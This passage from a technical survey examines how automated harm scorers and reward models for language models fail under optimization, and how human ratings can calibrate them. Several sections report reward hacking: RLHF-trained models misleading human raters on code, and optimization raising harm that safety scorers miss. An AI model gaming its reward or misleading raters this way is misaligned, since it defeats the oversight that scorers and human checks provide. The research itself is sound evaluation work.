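The coin-flip study's last remedy is ReliableBench, the 41 requests on which its scorers were most accurate. The scorers averaged 70% accuracy on these requests. Their average on all 100 requests was 57% according to the paper's text, or 53% according to a figure caption.

Some of that gain is probably luck. The balanced subset has only about 27 answers per request, so some requests will look easy by chance. Even if all 100 were equally hard, picking the 41 with the best results would raise the average by roughly 5 to 9 points. The paper reports that the chosen requests were easier across models and methods, but this evidence comes from the same labels used to choose them. New answers to those 41 requests, with new human labels, would show how much of the gain is real.

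Choosing requests this way also changes what the benchmark measures. The study found that accuracy varied between categories of harm, and its authors suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. If most of the dropped requests concerned propaganda, a new model version could become much worse at refusing them without its ReliableBench result changing. Developers could use the 41 requests for frequent automated comparisons but would still need people to rate answers to the other 59.

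## Reward-model experiments: how the gap grows with optimization

To find out how the gap between score and outcome grows as developers optimize against the score, researchers have to measure both repeatedly during optimization. The detoxification study needed thousands of human ratings to compare just eight model versions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided collecting so many human ratings by using a large model in place of the raters.

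### A large model in place of human raters

The scorers in this experiment were reward models, which take a request and an answer and return a number. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers so that the answer people preferred gets the higher number. They then use the model to train chatbots, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Gao and colleagues took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. The gold score is the outcome, and the proxy score is the surrogate.

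The researchers optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model wrote n answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they adjusted the language model step by step to make high-scoring answers more likely. They could calculate the gold score at every stage, which would have been impractical with human raters.

### KL divergence and the two curves

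Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far optimization has moved a model from where it started. For each answer, researchers take the logarithm of how many times more likely the optimized model is to give it than the original was. They then average over the optimized model's answers:

KL = sum over answers of P(answer) × log(P(answer) / Q(answer))

Here P is the optimized model's probability and Q is the original's. An unchanged model has a KL of 0. A model that stops giving half of its answers and doubles the probability of the rest has a KL of log 2, or 0.69. For best-of-n sampling, KL depends only on n:

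KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.19 for the best of 2, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 8.2 for the best of 10,000.

Gao and colleagues set the original model's average gold score to zero and plotted later scores against d = √KL. Two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the improvement fades. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per request. The reinforcement learning formula also rises and then falls, but it probably doesn't hold for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

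The proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d. If its slope is a, the gap in best-of-n sampling is about (a − α)d + βd², so it grows from the start and grows faster as optimization gets stronger. This is only an approximation, because a straight line didn't fit the proxy scores well.

The researchers chose the formulas by trying several on their own data, so a good fit to that data is weak evidence. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because they proposed it after seeing results for n only up to 1,000 and then found that it also fit results up to 60,000.

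The gold score rises at first because the early answers resemble those the proxy learned from, and among such answers a higher proxy score usually means a better answer. Stronger optimization produces answers unlike the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n sampling to produce the same change in gold score, so KL can't be used to compare the two methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise and fall with methods that train directly on preferences and have no separate reward model. With loose limits on KL, the models did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. GPT-4 judged the answers in that study.

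### Scorer size, labels and penalties

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores before the decline. Because the coefficients changed smoothly with size, Gao and colleagues could predict one proxy's peak gold score from the results for others.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training once on four times as many labels improved the proxies, but training four times on the same labels did not.

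The gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, unlike human raters' labels. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Dubois et al. added 25% label noise, about the level of disagreement in real preference data, and found that best-of-n results got worse once n exceeded 16.

The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL and the gap was almost the same.

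Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep a model close to its original behavior. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any KL, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Collecting new labels during training may work better. If developers use them to retrain the proxy k times, the reinforcement learning formula implies that the final gold score rises by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

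### A growing gap without a decline

The gap between proxy and gold scores can grow even while the gold score is still rising. Suppose the two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, each measured in standard deviations from its average. An answer's expected gold score is then 0.7 times its proxy score. The table shows the average results when a developer keeps the answer with the highest proxy score. The last column adds a rare flaw, explained below.

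| Answers per request | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap | Gold score with a rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 | −0.43 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.70 | 1.16 | −2.00 |

Without the flaw, the developer always gains from generating more answers, though by less than the rise in the proxy score. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for a proxy that equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Since the gold score in their experiments eventually fell, noise of this kind can't fully explain their results.

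One possible cause is that the relation between the proxy and gold scores changes at the extremes. In the last column, the proxy badly overrates one answer in 1,000, giving it a score of 5 when its gold score is −2. The answer with the highest proxy score is rarely one of these when picked from 10 answers, but it is one 63% of the time when picked from 1,000. These answers lower the overall correlation only from 0.70 to 0.68, so a developer who checked the correlation beforehand would hardly notice the flaw.

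### Heavy-tailed error

Another possible cause is that the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. They prove that if it is, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL while its answers are no better than the original model's.

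For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a million answers. If optimization makes such answers 1% of the total, the average reward rises by at least 10, at a KL of about 0.08. Errors above 100,000 are rarer, but making them 0.01% of answers raises the average reward by the same amount, at a KL of only about 0.001. In both cases nearly all answers are the same as before, so average quality hardly changes.

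The proof shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. More encouragingly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit. But they think real reward models probably violate the independence condition.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed, roughly normal scores, though one test on random text was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. Using the best text 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of more than 13. These results make heavy tails a less likely explanation for the declines seen so far. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiments mainly to answers unlike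 the proxy's training data.

Limiting Rényi divergence instead could give more protection. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that such a limit prevents unlimited growth in the proxy reward for a broad class of distributions. A safety scorer that returns a probability can't produce unlimited rewards in any case, but it can still have a rare flaw like the one in the table, which doesn't depend on enormous scores.

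### What a correlation can guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the original model's behavior. One example is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars. Average speed is a good proxy for short travel times when people drive normally. When the researchers trained the cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while everyone behind them waited indefinitely.

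Their main theorem gives a minimum for the true gain, with both gains in standard deviations and r as the correlation:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The χ² divergence is the average of P/Q over the optimized model's answers, minus 1. It penalizes large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily than KL does. For best-of-n sampling it equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1.

If r is 0.7 and the proxy scores are normal, the theorem guarantees some improvement for n from 2 to 11. It guarantees none for n of 12 or more, and at n = 100 it allows the gold score to fall by as much as 3.6 standard deviations. In the jointly normal example, the gold score rose by 1.76 standard deviations at n = 100, so a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with either a large improvement or a very large decline.

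Laidlaw and colleagues also tested penalties in RLHF, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The original model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best setting for each penalty, the score was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ². Both penalties prevented the drop, but the difference between them is small compared with the variation between training runs. Finding the best settings also required the true reward, which a developer relying on a scorer wouldn't have.

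### How far limited labels can take a model

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more labels. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If developers train a scorer on M comparisons and allow a KL of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

The formula assumes that answers have independent, normally distributed gold scores with standard deviation σ. A language model that moves by a KL divergence of K can then gain at most σ√(2K). The labels also limit the gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and only a share p of all answers is relevant to a given request, so the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Once K reaches about log(pM), further optimization can add little, because the labels don't contain enough information to identify better answers.

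To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, practically the same as log M at 99.0%. √M explained 80.3%, and M itself explained 57.1%.

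With the two larger proxies and consistent labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M. It also fitted well when the researchers added noise by changing about a third of the labels. These results are good evidence that the benefit of more labels grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The researchers increased M by adding requests, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results don't separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied requests.

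Under this law, ten times as many labels raises the useful K by log 10, or 2.3, which corresponds to selecting from about ten times as many answers. The gain increases much less. If every label is relevant to every request, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises its upper limit from 4.7 to 5.2 standard deviations. The useful K may be much lower for rare kinds of harm. If only one comparison in 1,000 is relevant to requests about chemical weapons, the useful K for those requests falls by log 1,000, or 6.9.

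The law describes the best achievable gain, not the point at which the outcome starts to fall, so a developer could use it to decide whether more labels are worth collecting but not to set a safe limit on optimization. Aouad and colleagues didn't use human preferences or train a language model against the proxies, and their gold scores weren't quite normally distributed.

### Tests with human ratings

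Nearly all studies of overoptimization use a model as the gold standard, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). Using a model in place of human raters probably affects the results. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, so a proxy may match a gold model more closely than it would match human ratings. Their experiments also leave out any difference between what raters choose and what they want.

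Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used real human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They gave more weight to items with high proxy scores and calculated how much the average human rating rose. For weak optimization, they predict:

human gain ≈ A√KL + B × KL

A is √2 times the covariance of the proxy score and the human rating, divided by the proxy score's standard deviation. B corrects for curvature and is negative when the gain starts to level off. Two scorers can have the same correlation with human ratings but different values of B, so correlation alone doesn't determine the curve.

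The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the items and tested the prediction on the rest. For human-rated summaries at a KL of 0.10, the average gain was 0.215 and the average prediction error was 0.017, or 0.031 without B. The method works well, but they checked it mainly up to a KL of 0.10. Choosing the better of two answers gives a KL of about 0.19, so the tests mainly cover much weaker optimization than developers normally use.

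Human ratings can also become unreliable as a model is optimized. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF raised human approval of programming answers by 14.3% but barely made the answers more correct. The raters' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Human ratings that were accurate for the original model may therefore be a poor standard for the optimized one, especially when the answers are technical.

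### Tests with safety scorers

Most of this research is about helpfulness, and safety may behave differently. A model can always avoid harm by refusing, and both people and a good scorer will rate a refusal harmless. Strong optimization for safety may therefore make a model less useful without making it more harmful. But scorers can miss harm, and two studies from 2026 examined what happens to the missed harm.

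Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, generated 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests. They removed the answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe, then selected the remaining answer that a reward model scored highest. With one answer per request, 9.1% of the answers that passed Llama Guard were unsafe. Selecting from 256 answers raised that share to 13.4% with one reward model and lowered it to 6.8% with another.

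The answers and the safety scorer were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the two reward models ranked the unsafe answers that Llama Guard had passed. Wachi and colleagues prove that if unsafe answers are sufficiently more common than safe ones among the very highest rewards, selection will almost always pick an unsafe one once n is large enough. This can happen even if the safety scorer makes very few errors. They used the HarmBench classifier rather than people to judge which answers were unsafe, so the percentages themselves are uncertain.

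In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two language models against Jev, a commercial scorer that returns a probability of harm. They used another scorer, Qwen3Guard, to count the harmful answers that Jev confidently passed. When the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm, this missed harm decreased in all 11 training runs, significantly in seven. In the main run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful requests. Harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so Jev missed a growing share of the remaining harm.

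Turning the same probability into a pass/fail reward had the opposite effect. Missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, even though the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have concluded the training had worked. Lee and colleagues suggest that a pass/fail reward gives the model fewer but larger signals, but they haven't shown that this caused the increase.

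Two people also labelled 200 answers from the end of two runs that used the probability as the reward. Among the answers that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, only 13.3% were harmful by the final human label. Qwen3Guard had therefore overstated the amount of missed harm by a factor of about seven to nine. The human labels are also weak evidence, because the two raters agreed little (kappa = 0.21). Nobody labelled answers from the pass/fail runs, so the evidence for an increase there still comes only from automated scorers.

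Every version of the Llama model trained only on Jev's probabilities was also rated less helpful than the original. Adding a reward for helpful answers to other requests reversed this result for Llama, but not for the other model.

### Why validation beforehand is not enough

A scorer's error rates measured on the original model's answers may not hold once optimization changes which answers the model gives. In each of the two safety studies, the scorer's errors on the original answers stayed the same, but missed harm rose with one reward and fell with another.

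Validation results may still help predict how well a scorer will hold up under optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on held-out labels withstood optimization about equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. But among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately a model ranked held-out answers and how good its own answers were.

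For best-of-n sampling with small n, validation can even guarantee a limit on how often selection returns a harmful answer that the scorer passes. Suppose a share ε of the original model's answers are harmful but pass the scorer. The chance that a set of n answers includes one of these is at most nε, so selection can't return one more often than that. If ε is 0.1%, the limit is 1% for the best of 10, but 100% for the best of 1,000. Confirming that ε is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 human ratings, as with the false-flag rate for AILuminate's top grade.

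Limiting KL doesn't provide the same protection in reinforcement learning. Training could raise the share of these answers from 0.1% to 10% at a KL of only 0.37. Best-of-3 sampling has a larger KL, 0.43, but can't raise the share above 0.3%. Training can also make a model frequently give answers that the original model gave too rarely to appear in any sample of practical size.

People therefore have to rate the optimized model's answers too. Rating them at several stages of training can show whether the answers have started to get worse while the score is still improving. If 1% of all answers at one stage are harmful ones that the scorer missed, and 3% are at a later stage, rating 1,000 random answers from each stage would reveal the increase about nine times out of ten.

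## Calibration on Chatbot Arena prompts: keeping a random sample of trusted ratings

A scorer's errors can change whenever a model changes, so a developer can't rely on one validation for long. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes collecting human ratings permanently, whereas developers usually set them aside after showing that a scorer agrees with people. Kim treats the human ratings as the measurement and uses the scores to make it more precise. The scorer can then meet a lower standard than full replacement requires, because a poor scorer widens the confidence interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

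*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested a related approach on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous language models. The approach builds on a simple way of combining scores and ratings.

### Average score plus average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average score on a large set of outputs. They then correct it with the average error on a small random sample that people have also rated:

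harm rate ≈ average score + average of (rating − score)

With N outputs that have only a score and n that have both, the variance of this estimate is:

variance = Var(rating − score)/n + Var(score)/N

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. Since N is usually very large, the width depends mostly on how much the ratings and scores differ.

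Suppose a developer scores 50,000 answers to harmful requests, and the scorer flags 33% of them. People rate another 500 answers drawn at random from the same source:

| | Rated harmful | Rated harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 130 | 25 |
| Passed | 15 | 330 |

The average error is (15 − 25)/500, or −2 percentage points, so the estimated harm rate is 31%. The rating and the score differ on 40 of the 500 answers, which gives a variance of 0.0796/500 + 0.2211/50,000, or 0.000164. The confidence interval runs from 28.5% to 33.5%.

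The 500 ratings alone would give 29%, with an interval from 25.0% to 33.0%. Without the scores, the developer would need about 1,260 ratings to get an interval as narrow as the combined one. The scores alone would give a narrow interval, from 32.6% to 33.4%, but it doesn't account for the scorer's errors and excludes the better estimate of 31%.

This method works with any scorer, however inaccurate, as long as people rate a random sample of the same kind of outputs and the developer built the scorer on other data. If the developer rewrites the grading prompt until it matches the 500 ratings, the scorer's error will shrink on those answers but may not shrink on the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians have long used the same formula and call it the difference estimator.

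The scores help more when they predict the ratings better. In simulations from *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026), 500 ratings and 1,000 additional scores were about as informative as 1,100 ratings when the correlation between scores and ratings was 0.9, but only about as informative as 500 when it was 0.1. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 ratings for intervals of this type, and a different method for smaller samples. Fifty is far too few for rare harms, because if 1% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 50 will contain no harmful answers about 60% of the time.

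### When scores make the estimate worse

Adding scores can also reduce precision. If harm is rare, the ratings hardly vary, while a scorer with many false flags introduces variation of its own. A later version of the method, PPI++, therefore gives the scores a weight, λ:

harm rate ≈ average rating + λ × (average score on unrated outputs − average score on rated outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the ratings. For yes/no measures and a very large number of scored outputs, the best λ is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful minus the share of passed outputs that are harmful. With large samples and the best λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one from ratings alone.

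Rogan and Gladen's correction, introduced earlier, uses the human ratings to estimate sensitivity and specificity instead of the average error. Writing J for (Se + Sp − 1), its approximate variance, as given by Lee and colleagues, is:

variance = [F(1 − F)/N + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁] / J²

Here F is the flag rate, p is the harm rate, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs that people rated.

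The table compares the standard errors of these methods, in percentage points, for a scorer with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, assuming 1,000 random human ratings and unlimited scores.

| Method | 30% of outputs harmful | 1% of outputs harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 1.45 | 0.31 |
| Average score plus average error | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 0.77 | 0.77 |
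| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.68 | 0.29 |

At a 30% harm rate, every method that uses the scores has roughly half the error of human ratings alone. At a 1% harm rate, two of these methods more than double the error, and even PPI++ barely reduces it. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the original prediction-powered method has a lower variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction when people rate a random sample of the same outputs.

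Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than human ratings alone. The scorer in the table meets their condition only if the harm rate is between about 6% and 94%. A scorer with equal sensitivity and specificity never meets it if both are below about 85%. None of the seven language models they tested on Chatbot Arena met it, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

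### When the correction for misclassification breaks

One advantage of Rogan and Gladen's correction is that the rated outputs don't need the same harm rate as the outputs under study. Suppose a developer validates the scorer from the table on a sample that is half harmful, then uses it on a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time. Missed harm and false flags are equally common in the validation sample, so the scorer's average error there is zero. Prediction-powered inference would therefore leave the model's estimated harm rate at the observed 5.9%, while Rogan and Gladen's correction would recover the true 1%.

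This depends on sensitivity and specificity staying the same, and on J being well above zero. The standard error is proportional to 1/J, so it is nine times as large at J = 0.1 as at J = 0.9, even before allowing for the scorer's additional errors.

Fiedler's exam data show both problems. On biology questions, one model was actually 4.8 percentage points better than the other, but the scorers judged its answers much less accurately. With one scorer, correcting both models with shared error rates put the better model 33 points behind. Estimating the error rates separately for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++, using human-checked answers from each model, put it 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but much too large.

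On maths questions, the scorer's J did not differ significantly between the two models, which were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put one model 8.9 points behind the other, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true difference. A small sample that shows no clear difference between two similar versions is therefore not enough reason for a developer to use the same error rates for both. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that can also account for a scorer being more accurate on some kinds of output than others.

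### More ratings where the scorer predicts poorly

Kim's design has two stages. The scorer first scores every output, and people then rate a subset that the developer chooses with known probabilities. If π is the probability that people rate a given output, the estimate is the average over all outputs of:

predicted rating + (rating − predicted rating)/π

The second term applies only to outputs that people rated. An output with a one-in-ten chance of being rated represents ten like it, so the error in its score counts ten times. Because the developer sets these probabilities, the estimate is valid even if the scores predict the ratings poorly.

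This lets a developer calculate the number of ratings in advance. Let n* be the number of ratings the study would need without a scorer, N the number of scored outputs and R² the share of variation in ratings that the scores predict. If every output has the same chance of selection:

N/n* = 1 + (1 − R²) × (1 − π)/π

Suppose a study would need n = 200 ratings without a scorer, and R² is 0.7. With 2,000 scored outputs, the study needs only 65 ratings. Scoring more outputs helps less and less, since the number of ratings can't fall below n(1 − R²), which is 60 here. For the scorer in the earlier table, R² is only 0.14 when 1% of outputs are harmful, so even unlimited scores would save at most 14% of randomly allocated ratings.

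Kim then allows π to vary between kinds of output. In one example, 500 outputs are of a kind the scorer predicts well (R² = 0.8) and 500 are of a kind it predicts poorly (R² = 0.3). The best allocation is 33 ratings for the first kind and 61 for the second, 94 in total. Collecting 150 ratings for the first kind and 45 for the second would take more than twice as many ratings for at least the same precision.

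That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because few developers would give most of their ratings to the outputs that the scorer predicts well. By Kim's formula, giving every output an equal chance of being rated would take about 101 ratings, seven more than the best allocation. In Kim's wider comparison, varying the probabilities saved at most 12.9% of ratings, and barely 2% when R² was 0.6 for one kind of output and 0.3 for the other. The developer also needs a pilot study to estimate R², and if that estimate is too high, the result will be less precise than planned.

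### Five configurations and 4,961 prompts

Landesberg and Narayan studied a harder problem, in which a developer calibrates the scorer on one model and wants to reuse the calibration on others. They drew 5,000 opening messages from English conversations on Chatbot Arena and kept the 4,961 with complete data. Five configurations answered every prompt:

1. Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt, which served as the base.
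2. The same model and prompt with a different random seed.
3. The larger Llama 3.1 405B.
4. Llama 3.3 70B with a modified system prompt.
5. A configuration that gave deliberately unhelpful and confusing answers.

A cheap model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored all the answers. The trusted labels were quality grades from GPT-5, rescaled to a 0–1 range, and cost about 16 times as much. No human raters took part, and neither model graded harm.

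The researchers used some of the base configuration's trusted labels to fit a function that predicts an answer's grade from its cheap score. A higher score never gives a lower predicted grade. A second version also used the answer's length, because language models often favour long answers. They then applied the function to the other configurations and compared the average predicted grades.

With trusted labels for 5% of the prompts, this method ranked 98.7% of pairs of configurations correctly. It cost $4.05 at the study's prices, while grading everything with GPT-5 would have cost $55. However, five configurations make only ten pairs, and four of those include the deliberately unhelpful one. Averaged across all sample sizes and shares of trusted labels, the method ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly. The raw scores ranked 90.9% correctly, and calibration without answer length raised this only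 to 91.8%, so most of the improvement came from adjusting for length.

Calibration mattered much more for estimating the quality of each configuration. The usual 95% confidence intervals around the raw scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs because, as in the example with 50,000 answers, they were narrow but centred on the wrong value. Calibrating the scores and treating the fitted function as exact raised coverage only to between 15% and 52%. Coverage reached about 95% when the researchers added the average error on the labelled answers and repeatedly refitted the function on resampled data. These figures leave out the unhelpful configuration, for which the calibration failed.

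The fitted function also preserves more information than a yes/no correction. In a separate test on 9,999 pairs of answers, the function's typical error was 0.004, compared with 0.061 for Rogan and Gladen's correction, and its intervals were nine times narrower. But when Landesberg and Narayan changed the mix of outcomes in the calibration data, their method was off by as much as 0.14 in either direction, while Rogan and Gladen's remained almost unbiased.

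### Testing whether the calibration transfers

To check whether a calibration applies to a new configuration, Landesberg and Narayan use the residual, which is the trusted label minus the predicted one. The average residual equals the error in the configuration's estimated quality:

average residual = average trusted label − average predicted label

If it is zero, the estimate is correct on average. This condition is weaker than Prentice's central condition, which requires labels and scores to have the same relation at every score. The test needs new labels for each configuration, and the researchers recommend 50 to 200. If a configuration fails, the developer should recalibrate on it or decline to report its absolute quality.

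The second, third and fourth configurations passed. The unhelpful one had an average residual of −0.31, so the calibrated scores overrated it by almost a third of the scale. It still ranked last, so the ranking alone would not have revealed the error. In a separate experiment on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini graded its own code, and the test showed that it overrated the code by 0.065. This result is stronger evidence than agreement between two language models because the outcome was whether the code passed its tests.

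A shift of −0.31 is easy to detect, but the differences between successive versions of a model are usually much smaller. For the yes/no scorer in the earlier table, the difference between rating and score has a standard deviation of about 0.22. With 200 ratings, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 4 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point shift with the same reliability would take more than 900 ratings, so a pass on 200 ratings doesn't justify claiming that one version is 2 points safer than another.

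Errors in different subgroups can also cancel. Suppose the calibrated scores predict that 10% of a new version's answers are harmful, both in English and in other languages, but the true rates are 8% in English and 28% in other languages. If nine tenths of the answers are in English, the overall rate is 10% and the average residual is zero, even though the scores miss almost two thirds of the harm in other languages. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing subgroups and each tenth of the score range separately, which requires more labels.

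Using GPT-5 for the trusted labels limits what the study shows about replacing human ratings. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano come from the same company and may make some of the same mistakes. If they do, GPT-4.1-nano's scores would predict GPT-5's labels better than they would predict human ratings. The method works the same way with human ratings, but a 5% sample may not be enough.

### Rare harms among unflagged answers

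Suppose a scorer flags 1,000 of 100,000 answers. People check all the flagged answers and a random 1,000 of the other 99,000, and find no harm in the unflagged answers they check. If a share p of the unflagged answers were harmful, the chance of finding none in n checks would be about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. With 1,000 checks the limit is 0.3%, so up to roughly 300 harmful answers may remain among the unflagged ones.

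| Unflagged answers checked, none harmful | Upper limit on harmful share | Harmful answers that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |

Reducing the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many ratings. If people found 200 harmful answers among the flagged ones, the developer could report only that the total is between 200 and about 500. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recommends reporting the upper limit a sample can support instead of the risk figure someone hoped to show.

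These limits hold only because the developer chose at random which answers to check. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that labels alone give no information about unchecked answers. Without random selection, all 98,000 unchecked answers could be harmful. The limits also assume that the raters recognise harm when they read it.

A popular model needs much lower limits on its rate of harmful outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that if one query in a million leads to a harmful output, a model that receives a million queries a day will produce about one harmful output a day. Its method generates answers with a less safe model, which produces harmful ones more often, and weights the results to estimate the original model's rate.

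*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the difference between a model's word probabilities before and after safety training to make failures more common, measure them, and extrapolate back to the original rate. With at most about 1,000 labelled outputs, the paper estimated failure rates as low as about one in 100,000. Direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands of outputs to estimate rates that low. The method could make rare harms practical to study, but someone still has to label the outputs accurately.

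### What random, score-based and subgroup samples can detect

Developers can choose an audit sample in several ways, depending on the failure they want to detect.

| Audit sample | Failures it can detect | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A change in the average error, even from a cause nobody expected | Rare harms and errors in small groups |
| Stratified by score | False flags and missed harm near the threshold | Harm with very low scores, if few ratings go there |
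| Stratified by subgroup | Errors that cancel between languages, topics or kinds of user | Errors in groups that nobody defined |

According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, sampling by score is valid even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as the developer chooses outputs at random within each score range and weights the results.

In the earlier example with a 1% harm rate, splitting 1,000 ratings equally between flagged and passed answers would reduce the standard error from 0.31 to 0.14 percentage points. But the 500 passed answers would usually include no harmful ones, and up to 0.6% of all passed answers could still be harmful. The gain in precision would therefore apply mostly to the flagged answers.

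A small sample can also leave a lot of uncertainty after weighting. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for models that use tools, one person checked 83 responses in Portuguese, chosen from four categories assigned by the test's scorer. After weighting by how often each category occurred among 16,822 responses, the estimated harmful share was 82.5%, compared with the scorer's 94.8%. The interval around the estimate was wide, from 69.4% to 92.9%, because each disagreement in a common category counted for many unchecked responses.

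Subgroup samples are useful when a problem affects a small share of traffic. Suppose 2% of the passed answers are in one language, and a tenth of those are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 answers in that language, with a 12% chance that none was harmful. A separate sample of 200 in that language should contain about 20 harmful answers. A sensible plan would combine a random sample with extra ratings near the threshold and in groups where the developer expects trouble. Because these samples all come from a single version, audits of whole interventions are still needed to show whether changes in score predict changes in harm across many versions.

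### A statistical model of scorer bias

Knowing the average error doesn't explain why a scorer is wrong. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed a regression method for this at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In its basic form, each grade depends on who gave it and which model wrote the answer:

underlying grade = overall average + grader + model + (grader × model)

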